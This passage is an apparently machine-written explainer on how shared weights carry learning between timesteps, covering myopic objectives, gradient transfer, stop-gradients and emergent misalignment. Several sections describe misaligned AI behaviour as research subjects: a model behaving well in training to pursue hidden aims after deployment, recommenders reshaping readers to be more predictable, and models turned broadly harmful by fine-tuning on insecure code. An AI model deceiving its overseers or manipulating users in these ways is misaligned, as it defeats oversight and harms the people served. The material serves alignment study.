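# Shared weights across timesteps: how learning from one step changes decisions at others

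## What does it mean for a learner to make every decision with the same weights?

A machine-learning model usually makes many decisions with a single set of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. A language model predicts the thousandth word of a document with the same weights it used for the first, and a program that picks stories for a news site uses the same weights for this morning's reader as for last night's. Training changes these weights, so training on one decision also alters others, including decisions the model has yet to face. This matters to some researchers in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what their designers intend) because they hope to build learners that consider only the current decision, and it is not obvious that shared weights allow this.

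### Weights, losses and updates

The smallest possible example has one weight. Suppose that a model forecasts how many days a slow postal service will need for a parcel, by multiplying the distance *x*, in hundreds of kilometres, by a weight *w*. The weight stands at 2. A parcel travels one hundred kilometres, so the forecast is 2 days, and the parcel takes 3. The loss is a number that measures how bad the forecast was. A common choice is the squared error, here (2 − 3)² = 1. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight changes, and for this loss it equals 2 × (2 − 3) × 1 = −2. The minus sign means that a larger weight would have given a smaller loss. Gradient descent therefore moves the weight a little way against the gradient, by an amount that a setting called the learning rate controls. With a learning rate of 0.1,

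$$w_{\text{new}} = 2 - 0.1 \times (-2) = 2.2$$

The forecast for that parcel rises to 2.2 days and the loss falls to 0.64. Large models have billions of weights and a gradient entry for each, but the update has the same form.

The update also changed forecasts for parcels that nobody had timed. The forecast for a journey of five hundred kilometres rose from 10 days to 11. The correction on the short route caused this change, because both forecasts use *w*.

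### Steps and episodes

A step is one decision or prediction, together with its input and the loss or reward that follows. Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss or raise a reward. What counts as a step depends on the system. For an online predictor, such as a parcel model that learns after every delivery, a step is a single forecast. The model receives an input, makes its forecast, receives the true outcome, and updates its weights before the next input arrives.

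A recurrent network reads a sequence while carrying a memory along. At each position *t* it computes a new memory, the hidden state *h*, from the old one and the current input:

$$h^{(t)} = f(h^{(t-1)}, x^{(t)}; \theta)$$

The weights, θ, have no index *t* because the network applies the same function with the same weights at every position. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville note in *Sequence Modeling*, a chapter of their textbook *Deep Learning*, that the step index can refer to a place in the sequence rather than a time. The loss for the whole sequence is the sum of the losses at its steps. The textbook chapter *Recurrent Neural Networks* draws the network out position by position, so that it looks like an ordinary layered network with the same parameters repeated at every time step.

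Transformers, the networks behind most current language models, read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A step is one position in the text, where the model predicts the next token and incurs a loss on that prediction. The intermediate results that the model computes at one position stay available at later ones, in place of a single running memory. Wu, Morris and Levine, in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (2024), start from the known fact that these results hold information that later predictions use. When a model learns to predict existing documents, the text is fixed, so however badly the model predicts the sixth word, it reads the real sixth word next. An earlier step can then affect a later one through the stored results, but not by changing the text.

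In reinforcement learning, the learner is a policy, a rule that turns situations into actions. Each step consists of a situation, an action and a reward, and the action helps determine the next situation. For example, a robot that turns left will see different things from one that turns right. So a step can affect later steps by changing the robot's situation, as well as through any memory the robot has.

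An episode is a run of steps that ends with a reset, which returns the environment, the memory or both to a starting state. For example, the pieces go back to their squares after a game of chess, and a language model starts each new document with nothing in memory. A recommender that serves readers for years may have no natural episodes. A reset doesn't change the weights, so any changes that training made to them during one episode are still there at the start of the next.

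An engineer could instead give each position in a sequence its own weights, called untied weights. The chapter by Goodfellow and his coauthors illustrates the problem with two sentences, "I went to Nepal in 2009" and "In 2009, I went to Nepal". A model that extracts the year needs to recognise it as either the sixth word or the second. With separate weights, it would have to learn the rules of the language again at every position. If one position needs a million weights, a thousand positions would need a billion, and the model would still have none for position 1,001. A shared set of weights works at any length and needs far fewer training examples.

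Untied weights would make little sense for an online predictor or a policy. Each step happens once, so a set of weights used only for that step would learn from one example and never be used again. The purpose of sharing weights is to carry what is learned at one step over to others, which also causes the changes that no one asked for, such as the extra day on the long parcel route.

### Scoring one step at a time

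A designer who trains a policy has to decide how much later rewards should count. The usual device is a discount factor, γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks each reward according to its distance in the future:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps later counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. At γ = 0, an action is scored only on its immediate reward, and the training objective is called myopic. Ordinary training on separate labelled examples is myopic in the same way because each loss compares one prediction with one answer, even though no one has chosen a discount factor.

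*Open Problems in Myopia*, a post by the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger and a coauthor, illustrates the idea with a button that gives an agent a reward of +1 in this round and −10 in the next. An agent that values the next round's reward at γ times the present one's will value a press at 1 − 10γ, so it should press only when γ is below 0.1. A fully myopic agent, with γ = 0, should press every time.

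The two authors want the agent to press, because they treat deception as giving up reward now to get more later. A model with aims of its own might behave well throughout training, even when this sets those aims back, so that it can pursue them once it is in use. An agent that reliably takes the +1 does not make that sort of trade. They also give a milder example, in which the model's task is to imitate a person. A model that looked ahead might hand the person an overly simple plan, because a person carrying out a simple plan is easier to imitate later. A model that gains nothing from the later imitation has no reason to do this.

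*Non-myopia stories* uses "myopic" more broadly, to describe a model that optimizes only for results within the current training episode, even if it plans many steps ahead inside it. The narrower sense is the relevant one for learners that share weights across steps, so from here on, a "myopic objective" is one that scores each step only on its own result.

### Learners that change their own inputs

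The best-developed case for myopia concerns systems whose outputs affect their later inputs. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) named this phenomenon in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. A distributional shift is any change over time in the data a model receives, and it is auto-induced when the model's own behaviour causes it. If a crash-prediction program trained on summer data is later used on snowy roads, the shift is not auto-induced, because the program did not cause the snow.

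The main example is a news recommender judged by how accurately it predicts what readers will click. Its accuracy can rise because it gets better at predicting or because its readers become easier to predict. Its choice of stories can make readers easier to predict in two ways. Inflammatory stories may attract readers with extreme views and drive away moderate ones, which changes who the readers are. The stories may also change what a given reader wants. Exposure to a fake news story makes people rate it as more accurate, and presumably makes them more interested in such stories later. Either change can raise the measured accuracy, but the publisher wanted better predictions about the readers it already had.

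Some shifts of this kind are beneficial. A collision alarm that works well prevents the crashes it warns of, so its later data contain fewer crashes. A system can also cause a shift without gaining anything from it. Krueger and colleagues cite a medical case in which asthmatic patients had a lower predicted risk from pneumonia because doctors had been treating them more aggressively. If a hospital used that prediction to justify milder treatment, the prediction would become false.

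Causing a shift is different from having an incentive to cause it. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, an incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would raise performance. It is revealed to a learner that, with unlimited capacity and experience, would come to show the behaviour more often than chance, and hidden from a learner that would not. If some types of reader are easier to predict, the incentive to drive the others away is present whatever algorithm the publisher uses. The designer hopes to hide it from the learner, which would be simpler than listing every way of manipulating a reader and attaching a penalty to each. Even then, a recommender could still change its readers by accident.

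A myopic objective seems like the obvious way to hide the incentive to change the readers, because changing them can only improve future performance, which the objective does not score. In *Partial Agency*, Abram Demski similarly argues that even if a predictor network could tamper with its later training data, training would put little pressure on it to do so, because the gradient does not specially favour an answer on one example for making another example easier.

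That argument considers each step separately, but the same weights make the decision at every step. Suppose that the recommender shows a reader an inflammatory story on Monday, the reader acquires a taste for such stories, and on Tuesday the reader clicks on another. The training signal credits only Tuesday's choice. But the update changes the same weights that chose Monday's story, so it also makes choices like Monday's more likely, both for this reader and for readers who have no such taste yet. This happens even though the recommender was never rewarded for changing a reader. The recommender may just be following the tastes of readers it happens to change. But the loop may also end up favouring choices *because* of what they do to readers, in which case the myopic objective has failed. Krueger and colleagues warn that making a learner myopic is harder than it sounds, and in their toy tests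 some learners with γ set to zero did give up immediate reward for later reward.

### Myopic objectives and myopic behaviour

A learner's objective is not enough to tell us how it makes decisions. Hubinger and his coauthor distinguish myopic training from myopic cognition, which is a way of choosing that ignores later consequences. They hold that myopic training may produce myopic cognition but does not guarantee it.

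The AI researcher Richard Ngo argues that training a useful agent myopically requires the supervisor to score each action by its likely long-term results. To do well on those scores, the agent may have to reason about the long term just as an ordinary reinforcement learner would, even though γ is zero throughout.

The button shows another way the two can differ, which depends on the decisions having a common source. Suppose an agent can reason about its own situation and knows that the same procedure decided in the last round. Its predecessor then very probably made the choice it is about to make. If it presses, it should expect +1 from its own press and −10 from its predecessor's, for a total of −9. If it refrains, it should expect zero. Refraining is therefore better even when the agent counts only the current round's reward. A simple learner is unlikely to reason this way, because it has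 no model of its predecessors, but when the weights are shared, it is almost literally true that the same procedure decides each time.

A learner's behaviour can also match its objective. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) trained transformers from reward alone to act over a series of steps. Those rewarded for the final outcome behaved most like an ideal planner that takes all later steps into account. Those trained with γ at zero, and rewarded for the information or apparent progress that each action brought immediately, behaved most like a rule that looks one step ahead. Raising γ moved the trained policies from the short-sighted pattern to the planning one. Unlike the scores that worry Ngo, the one-step reward in these experiments did not include any calculation of what an action would be worth later.

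## How does a gradient taken at one step change behaviour at another?

The training gradient for shared weights is a sum of gradients, some measuring how a decision affected the loss at its own step and others how it affected later losses. A simple way to separate them is to treat each step as if it had its own weights, then treat the weights as shared again at the end.

### One copy of the weights for each step

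Suppose that step 1 uses a copy θ₁ of the weights, step 2 uses θ₂, and so on. All the copies hold the same numbers, but on paper one of them can change while the others stay put. The loss at step *j*, written ℓⱼ, depends on copy *j*, which makes that decision. It may also depend on earlier copies, through memory or the environment. It can't depend on later copies. With three steps there are nine derivatives, and three of them are always zero:

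| | Loss at step 1 | Loss at step 2 | Loss at step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy 1 | direct | influence | influence |
| Copy 2 | zero | direct | influence |
| Copy 3 | zero | zero | direct |

The diagonal entries of the table are direct terms, which show how a step's weights affect that step's own loss. The entries above the diagonal are influence terms, which show how an earlier step's weights affect the loss at a later step.

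Now set the copies equal again. Any change to the shared weights changes every copy by the same amount, so by the chain rule the effects add up:

$$\nabla_\theta \ell = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=i}^{n} \left.\frac{\partial \ell_j}{\partial \theta_i}\right|_{\theta_1=\dots=\theta_n=\theta}$$

In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine derive this upper-triangular sum for transformers. They identify the off-diagonal terms as the training signal that would lead a model to compute information at one position for use in its predictions at later ones.

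Influence terms arise from whatever links one step to another. In a transformer, the link is the set of stored results. Step 3 can read what step 1 stored, or what step 2 stored after reading step 1. The derivative of step 3's loss with respect to copy 1 of the weights contains one product for each of these two routes, and the number of routes doubles with every extra step in between. When the link is a reader's tastes or a robot's surroundings, the terms are harder to compute because the program usually has no formula to differentiate. Reinforcement learning estimates them by trial and error, crediting each action with the rewards that follow it. Setting the discount factor γ to zero removes these terms from the update.

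Whether a term counts as direct or influence depends partly on which step a computation is assigned to. When a transformer reads a stored result from an earlier position, it first multiplies that result by certain weights. Wu, Morris and Levine count this multiplication as part of the later step. If they had counted it as part of the earlier step, some of their direct terms would have been influence terms.

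The table has no cell for transfer because transfer happens after the terms are added, when training applies the total to the one set of weights that every step uses. A direct term from step 2 therefore changes what the model does at step 1, even though step 1 had no part in producing that term.

### A worked example with two steps

In a simple example, two steps share a weight that is a single number. Step 1 does best with a weight of 0, and step 2 with a weight of 1. Each unit of weight at step 1 also lowers the loss at step 2 by *b* = 0.4.

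$$\ell_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\theta_1^2 \qquad\qquad \ell_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta_2 - 1)^2 - b\,\theta_1$$

The direct terms are θ₁ and θ₂ − 1, and the influence term is −0.4. Training settles where the terms it uses for each weight sum to zero. A shared weight has a single sum that combines the terms from both steps, so if training uses only the direct terms, the weight settles where θ + (θ − 1) = 0.

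| Terms in the update | Separate weights (θ₁, θ₂) | Shared weight θ |
|---|---|---|
| Direct terms only | (0, 1) | 0.5 |
| Direct and influence terms | (0.4, 1) | 0.7 |

With separate weights and no influence term, step 1 stays at 0 and does not reduce the loss at step 2. Sharing the weights moves step 1 to 0.5, further than the 0.4 reached with separate weights and the influence term. At 0.5, step 1 has an avoidable loss of 0.125 and lowers the loss at step 2 by 0.2. Someone who saw only this behaviour might conclude that the model had learned to trade a higher loss at step 1 for a lower loss at step 2.

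But *b* did not affect the result, because the direct terms give 0.5 whether *b* is 0.4, zero or negative. Suppose the best weight for step 2 is now −1 and everything else stays the same. The direct terms balance where θ + (θ + 1) = 0, so the shared weight settles at −0.5. Step 1's weight now adds 0.2 to the later loss instead of subtracting 0.2. The influence term still pushes the weight upwards, so including it would give −0.3.

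If the shared weight starts at 0, with the original target of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, step 1 has no loss, so its direct term is 0. Step 2's direct term is −1, so a single update raises the weight to 0.1. This doesn't change the decision already made at step 1, but the next time the model runs step 1, it will use a weight of 0.1 and do slightly worse at that step's own task.

So transfer helps a later step when the decision that scores well there would also have helped that step if the model had made it earlier. This may be true of the news recommender, because the stories that earn clicks on Tuesday are the kind that readers came to like by seeing them on Monday. If such stories earned clicks on Tuesday but put off readers who had seen them on Monday, the same update would worsen the recommender's later results.

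### How large is the transfer?

For a small update, a short formula gives the answer. Let *f*(*x*) be the model's output for an input *x*, and let ∇*f*(*x*) be the gradient of that output, which lists how strongly it responds to each weight. The update from step *j* moves the weights by −η ℓ′ⱼ ∇*f*(*xⱼ*). Here η is the learning rate and ℓ′ⱼ is the slope of the loss, meaning how fast the loss at step *j* changes as the output there changes. To find the effect on the output at step *i*, take the dot product of this movement with the output gradient at step *i*:

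$$\Delta f(x_i) \approx -\,\eta\; \big(\nabla f(x_i)\cdot\nabla f(x_j)\big)\; \ell'_j$$

A dot product multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds the results. The dot product of the two outputs' gradients is large when changing the same weights strongly affects both outputs in the same direction.

We can check the formula on the parcel forecast from the introduction. The forecast is the weight times the distance in hundreds of kilometres, so its gradient is the distance. For journeys of one hundred and five hundred kilometres, the dot product of the gradients is 1 × 5 = 5. The slope of the loss was −2 and the learning rate was 0.1, so the formula gives a change of −0.1 × 5 × (−2) = 1, which matches the extra day on the long route. The result is exact because the forecast is linear in its weight. In a neural network, the formula is an approximation that gets worse as the update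 gets larger.

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) named this dot product the neural tangent kernel. They proved that it describes how a network's outputs change during gradient descent, and that it stays constant throughout training in the limit of infinite width. In real networks, it changes during training.

A language model has an output for every possible token, so its kernel is a table of numbers for each pair of inputs. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) presents Ren and Sutherland's version of the formula for this case and applies it to the first token of an answer, because a whole answer is a chain of predictions and harder to analyse. How long such a formula stays useful depends on how fast the kernel changes. In an experiment on handwritten digits, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) found the kernel fairly stable throughout training. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables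 MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) reports that Ren and Sutherland checked a looser condition for language models, namely that the relative influence of one training example on other inputs stays roughly the same during fine-tuning (the further training of a model that already works). The kernel is therefore a reasonable guide to which decisions an update will affect most, but a poor way to calculate the combined result of thousands of updates.

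The dot product of two steps' gradients is the same in either order, so an update from step 9 changes decisions like the one at step 2, and vice versa. Within an episode, however, an action can affect only later steps.

The formula gives the change in an output, which may reduce or increase the error. If the five-hundred-kilometre journey really takes 12 days, raising the forecast from 10 days to 11 cuts the squared error from 4 to 1. If the journey takes 9 days, the same change raises the squared error from 1 to 4. Riemer, Cases and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference*, distinguish these cases by the dot product of the two loss gradients. They call it transfer when the dot product is positive, because learning one example then improves the other, and interference when it is negative, because learning one example then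 undoes some of the other. Both are transfer in the wider sense of a change that shared weights carry from one step to another.

Transfer is zero when the two output gradients have a dot product of zero. This is always true of a lookup table, which stores a separate number for every input, because updating one entry doesn't change the others. In a model that adds up weighted features of its input, it is true whenever the two lists of features are orthogonal. The features (1, 0) and (0, 1) are orthogonal because they use different weights. Inputs that share weights can also be orthogonal, so sharing makes transfer possible but doesn't guarantee it. For example, (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal even though both use both weights. An update that raises both weights equally changes the first output but not the second, because the two changes cancel in the second.

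Transfer is large when the model represents two inputs in similar ways and its outputs respond strongly to the weights. It depends on the network's design as well as the data. *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning* (2019) measured the kernel in networks that estimate the long-run value of an action. The networks had one to four hidden layers of 32 to 256 units, and the inputs were 1,000 pairs of situations and actions from each of three simulated robots. For each pair, the paper compared the average kernel entry linking it to the other pairs with its entry for itself. Networks whose units compute a sine function stood out, with large entries for each pair itself and small ones between pairs. An update to such a network changes the targeted value a lot and the others relatively little. The networks had random weights when measured, so training could change the pattern.

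### Situations that must share an answer

How often each step occurs affects where a shared weight settles. If step 2 in the worked example occurred three times as often as step 1, the direct terms would balance where θ + 3(θ − 1) = 0, so the shared weight would settle at 0.75 instead of 0.5. Separate weights would stay at 0 and 1 whatever the frequencies.

Imani, Graves and White (2018), in *An Off-policy Policy Gradient Theorem Using Emphatic Weightings*, built a small environment in which this sensitivity makes training go wrong. From the start state S0, action A0 leads to state S1 and action A1 leads to state S2. The better action is A0 in S1 and A1 in S2, but the two states are aliased, meaning the policy receives the same input in both, so it must choose A0 with the same probability in each. The best policy under this restriction takes A0 everywhere.

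The learner improves its policy with data from another policy, which chose A1 three-quarters of the time, so S0 makes up 50% of the data, S1 12.5% and S2 37.5%. Imani and colleagues started the learner near the best policy, with a 90% probability of A0, and trained it with a common shortcut called the semi-gradient, which weights each state by its share of the data. The learner moved away from the best policy and ended up preferring A1 in every state.

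For example, if A0 earns 2 in S1, A1 earns 1 in S2, and nothing else earns anything, the pull towards A0 in the aliased states is 0.125 × 2 = 0.25 and the pull towards A1 is 0.375 × 1 = 0.375, so the shared choice moves towards A1. As the learner picks A0 less often in S1, going to S1 earns less on average, and the learner gradually comes to prefer A1 at the start as well.

The full gradient also accounts for how much other states depend on what happens in S1 and S2. From S0, the learner goes to S1 90% of the time and to S2 the other 10%. Without discounting, this raises the weight of S1 to 0.125 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.575 and that of S2 to 0.375 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.425. The pulls are now 1.15 towards A0 and 0.425 towards A1, so the learner keeps the better policy. The semi-gradient scores each action by its long-run return, so it isn't myopic. It fails here because the learner must act the same way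 in S1 and S2, and the semi-gradient weights those states wrongly.

If the policy had separate entries for S1 and S2, it would learn the best action for each state under either weighting. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic with Emphatic Weightings* (Graves, Imani and colleagues, 2021) shows that the same holds for any model flexible enough to choose the best action in every state at once. The paper suggests that this helps to explain why semi-gradient methods often work well with large networks. A large language model can usually tell two contexts apart, so it need not end training with a compromise between them. During training, an update made in one context can still change its behaviour in the other.

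A learner that affects its own inputs can change how often it trains on each kind of step. A recommender that drives moderate readers away will train on fewer of them, and any compromise in its shared weights will shift towards the readers who remain. This happens even without an influence term in the gradient, because the shift comes from a change in how often each kind of step contributes a direct term.

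Sharing weights can also undermine the mathematics behind a training method. *On the Role of Weight Sharing During Deep Option Learning* (Riemer, Cases and colleagues, 2019) examined agents that choose among longer courses of action, called options, such as walking to a door. One component chooses an option, another picks the actions while the option runs, and a third decides when to stop. Earlier theorems about training these components assumed that they shared no weights. That can be true of lookup tables, but in deep networks the components had always shared most of their weights.

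Redoing the derivation with one set of weights for everything gives a corrected rule, which multiplies the update to the component that chooses options by the probability that the current option is about to end. This concentrates training on the moments when the agent has to choose an option. On Atari games, the corrected rule made learning more stable and faster when the options were long.

### Transfer between the steps of an agent

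Transfer might be expected to be strong in language-model agents, because the prompt at each step describes the task and everything that has happened so far, and so differs from the previous prompt by little more than one new observation. In *Rethinking Reward Miscalibration of GRPO in Agentic RL*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested for transfer in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. They took pairs of steps from an agent's recorded attempts, made a single gradient update on one step of each pair, and measured the change in the probability of the recorded action at the other. The probability shifted noticeably, and most when the two steps had the same action but different inputs. The steps in ALFWorld were also markedly more alike than the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions.

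Liu and colleagues use this to explain why trained agents keep making certain mistakes, such as repeating an action that achieved nothing. They studied GRPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning method in which the model attempts each task several times. An attempt's advantage is its score minus the average score of the group, in units of the group's spread, and every action in the attempt receives that advantage. On the usual explanation, mistakes survive because they sometimes occur in successful attempts and share the credit. But mistakes also occur in failed attempts, and often more frequently. If an agent makes a mistake with probability *q*, and the mistake adds *r* to the risk of failure, then attempts that contain it score *r*(1 − *q*) below the average. Multiplying by how often the mistake occurs, and leaving out the spread, gives its expected advantage:

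$$-\,q\,r\,(1-q)$$

This is negative for any harmful action that the agent doesn't take every time, so training should discourage the mistake. But the agent kept repeating actions in the experiments, even though repeated actions were more common in failed attempts. The share of repeated actions that the agent produced in five out of ten trials even rose during training.

The proposed cause is transfer from good actions at similar steps, which the analysis treats as a constant push in favour of the mistake. The penalty is strongest when *q* is 0.5 and shrinks as *q* rises towards 1. With *r* = 0.2, it is 0.05 at *q* = 0.5 but only 0.018 at *q* = 0.9. If the push is 0.03, a rare mistake becomes more likely until its probability reaches about 18%, and stays there, while one that starts above 82% keeps becoming more likely. In practice, the push weakens as the good actions become nearly certain,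 because their advantage shrinks. Some mistakes should therefore become more common for a while and then decline, as some did in the experiments.

To weaken the coupling, the team trained the agent to classify actions as good or bad as well as to choose them, which should push its internal representations of good and bad actions apart. The average ALFWorld score of a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters rose from 80.8 to 86.5, and its score on task categories absent from training rose from 69.7 to 81.5. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the same scores rose from 89.7 to 92.0 and from 85.1 to 89.8. The larger gains on unfamiliar tasks fit the explanation, because training can't penalise mistakes on those tasks directly, so any improvement has to transfer from similar steps.

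The scores alone don't prove it, because the classification task also gave the agent extra information, including judgments from a stronger model, and the method put warnings about common mistakes into the prompt. A more direct sign is that the estimated influence between actions of the same quality, relative to that between good and bad actions, grew well beyond its level under ordinary GRPO.

### Transfer to unrelated questions

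Updates can also change answers that seem to have little to do with the training examples. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models on coding answers that contained security holes. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the models then wrote insecure code and also gave toxic and harmful answers to general questions. This effect, known as emergent misalignment, was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear when the training code was secure, or when the request presented the insecure code as educational, so training on insecure code alone doesn't seem to be enough to cause it.

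This change must have come through the weights. A coding answer in a training document can't alter the memory or surroundings of a conversation months later, so no influence term connects the two. Influence terms do connect the tokens within a single coding answer, and ordinary fine-tuning includes them in its updates. The experiment therefore shows that training on one kind of answer changes others, but it doesn't show how much of the change comes from direct terms alone.

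The size of the effect is harder to measure. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) points out that most measurements depend on a small set of questions, the choice of judge and the thresholds for counting an answer as misaligned. These measurements can also count a loss of ability as misalignment. The team tested 8 models and 13 training sets against matched harmless controls, and found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways.

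If emergent misalignment is transfer, it should be strongest on questions that the model represents similarly to the training examples. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports this pattern. Before fine-tuning, the experimenters measured how far each test question lay from the centre of the training data in the model's internal representations. This distance strongly predicted how misaligned the model's answer later became. Training examples phrased as requests for advice, like the test questions, also caused much more misalignment than examples with the same underlying content phrased as code to complete.

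Distance between representations is related to the kernel but not identical to it. In a network's last layer, the gradient of an output with respect to the weights is the internal representation, so the dot product of two representations is that layer's contribution to the kernel. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar connection after training. Fine-tuning shifted the model's internal activity on training prompts and on test prompts in directions that overlapped moderately or highly.

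We can use the kernel to identify which questions an update is likely to affect, but it doesn't explain why the model represents insecure code and harmful advice in related ways. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises several proposed explanations. One is that models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets converge on a common internal direction for general misalignment, because a broad change of character fits the data more easily and more stably than a narrow rule about code. Zhang and colleagues searched for a narrower solution by varying the learning schedule. They found no strong run that kept the model more generally aligned while fitting the training data equally well.

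## What does stop-gradient remove, and what does it leave?

Stop-gradient is an instruction to treat a number as a constant when training computes gradients. The number still goes into every calculation that uses it, but its derivative counts as zero:

$$\operatorname{sg}(x) = x \qquad\qquad \frac{d}{dx}\operatorname{sg}(x) = 0$$

No ordinary function can return its input unchanged and also have a slope of zero, because a function that returns its input unchanged has a slope of 1. In *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson therefore treat the operator as notation for a software command, which is called "stop_gradient" in the programming library TensorFlow and "detach" in PyTorch.

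For example, *x*² can be written as *x* × *x*. When *x* is 3, the value is 9 and the slope is 6. With a stop-gradient on one factor, the value is still 9 but the slope is 3. With a stop-gradient on both, the slope is 0. So adding a stop-gradient doesn't change a model's current outputs, only how training will change them.

### Influence terms and transfer

Putting a stop-gradient on everything that a step passes to later steps removes the influence terms. Step 2 still receives what step 1 produced, but step 2's loss no longer has a derivative with respect to step 1's copy of the weights. The direct terms from all the steps still add up in the shared weights, so transfer continues as before.

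In the two-step example from the previous section, this stop-gradient leaves only the direct terms, and the shared weight settles at 0.5. Step 1 would stay at 0 if it had its own weight, so the whole shift is transfer from step 2. A stop-gradient could block that transfer only by preventing step 2's loss from changing the weights at all, and then the model would learn nothing from step 2.

The cut also leaves the forward link from step 1 to step 2. That link had no effect on where the direct terms balanced in the earlier example, because the best weight for step 2 was 1 whatever step 1 did. Suppose instead that the best weight for step 2 rises with the weight at step 1:

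$$\ell_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\theta_1^2 \qquad\qquad \ell_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\theta_2 - 1 - c\,\operatorname{sg}(\theta_1)\big)^2$$

Let *c* be 0.5. Step 2's direct term pulls the shared weight up. This changes what step 1 passes on, which raises the target for step 2. The direct terms balance where θ + (θ − 1 − 0.5θ) = 0, so the weight settles at about 0.67. Without the link it would settle at 0.5, so the link changes the outcome of training even though no derivative passes along it.

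The total loss is lowest at a weight of 0.4, where it is 0.40, and rises to 0.44 at 0.67. The difference arises because raising the shared weight by 0.1 also raises step 2's target by 0.05, so the gap between them closes by only 0.05. The direct term is calculated as if the target were fixed and the gap closed by the full 0.1. Training therefore adds too much loss at step 1 for an improvement at step 2 that is only about half as large as the direct term implies.

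### Where to make the cut

In a transformer, a later step processes what it reads from earlier steps, so "everything that a step passes to later steps" is imprecise. At each layer, the model has a list of numbers, called the hidden state, for every position in the text. When a later position reads an earlier one, the model multiplies the earlier position's hidden state by two sets of weights. The key weights produce a key, which helps determine how strongly the later position attends to the earlier one. The value weights produce the information that the later position receives.

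The stop-gradient can go before or after this multiplication. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine put it before. The later step applies the key and value weights to a detached copy of the earlier hidden state, so the loss at the later step still trains those weights. The model can therefore learn to find and extract useful information from earlier positions. But no gradient from the later loss reaches the calculations that produced the earlier hidden states, so that loss doesn't train the earlier steps to prepare information for later use.

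If the stop-gradient came after the multiplication by the key and value weights, the keys and values from earlier positions would be constants too. Those weights would then receive gradients only from each position's attention to itself. No loss would train them to carry information from earlier positions to later ones, so the model would probably use that information less well. Either design could be called myopic, so a comparison between myopic and ordinary training depends partly on where the engineer puts the stop-gradient.

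The model can still compute all positions in parallel with the cut in place. In Wu, Morris and Levine's version, every hidden state has an original and a detached copy. Its own position uses the original, through which gradients flow as usual, and later positions use the copy.

### Where myopic descent settles

Wu, Morris and Levine call gradient descent without the influence terms myopic descent. To describe where it ends up, they separate the weights of the current step from those of the steps before it. A set of weights is myopic if no other weights would give a lower total loss at the current steps while the earlier steps keep using the original ones:

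$$\tilde\theta \in \arg\min_{\theta}\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i(\tilde\theta, \dots, \tilde\theta, \theta)$$

The same weights θ̃ appear on both sides, so they are a fixed point, meaning that they are the best response to a past in which the model already used them. In the example with *c* = 0.5, if the earlier step uses 0.67, the target at step 2 is 1.33, and the best compromise between 0 and 1.33 is 0.67 again. If the earlier step uses 0.4, which is the weight that minimises the total loss, the target is 1.2 and the best compromise is 0.6, so myopic descent would move the weight away from 0.4.

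The definition holds the past fixed when choosing the shared weight. A simpler definition, which only minimised the sum of the losses, would favour weights that make earlier steps help later ones, because changing the shared weight would also change those earlier steps.

Wu, Morris and Levine prove that myopic descent converges to myopic weights, for some choice of learning rate, when the loss meets three conditions. They treat the loss as a function of the past weights and the present weights. Two of the conditions are that this function is smooth, meaning its gradient doesn't change too abruptly, and strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards in every direction by at least some fixed amount. A strongly convex function has exactly one lowest point.

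The third condition is forward bias. When the shared weights move, the sum of the direct terms changes because each step uses different weights and because later steps receive different inputs from earlier ones. The change in weights normally pushes the weights back, but the change in inputs can push them further away. Forward bias requires the combined effect to push back in every direction and at every setting of the weights. It also limits how much stronger the push can be in one direction than in another.

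In the example, the push back from the present has a strength of 2, with 1 from each step, and the push away through the past has a strength of *c*, so the loss is forward-biased when *c* is less than 2. If *c* is 3, the target at step 2 rises three times as fast as the weight. Starting from 0 with a learning rate of 0.1, myopic descent moves the weight to 0.1, then 0.21, then 0.331, and the weight keeps growing without limit. The loss is still smooth and strongly convex, and ordinary gradient descent, which includes the influence term, would settle at −0.4.

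This problem arises only with shared weights. Wu, Morris and Levine also prove a version of the theorem for separate weights that doesn't require forward bias. In that case, step 1 settles first because nothing before it affects its loss. Step 2 then has a stable input and can settle too, and so on through the sequence. With *c* = 3, separate weights would settle at 0 and 1. Sharing weights creates a feedback loop, because an update made for step 2 also changes the input it receives from step 1.

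Real networks need not meet any of the three conditions. Two hidden units in a layer can swap all their weights without changing the model's outputs, so a network's loss usually has many equally good minima and can't be strongly convex. Some common components have kinks, which break smoothness. Wu, Morris and Levine call forward bias plausible for transformers, because the past reaches the current step only through attention, while the current step also depends on its own feedforward layers. They do not prove it, and the effects of the many earlier positions in a long text could add up.

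The theorem also assumes plain gradient descent on the exact expected loss, but the paper's transformers learned from batches of examples with a more complicated update rule. Training still produced working language models, so useful learning does not require the theorem's conditions. Without them, though, the theorem does not guarantee that the trained weights are myopic as defined.

### Cuts that no one adds

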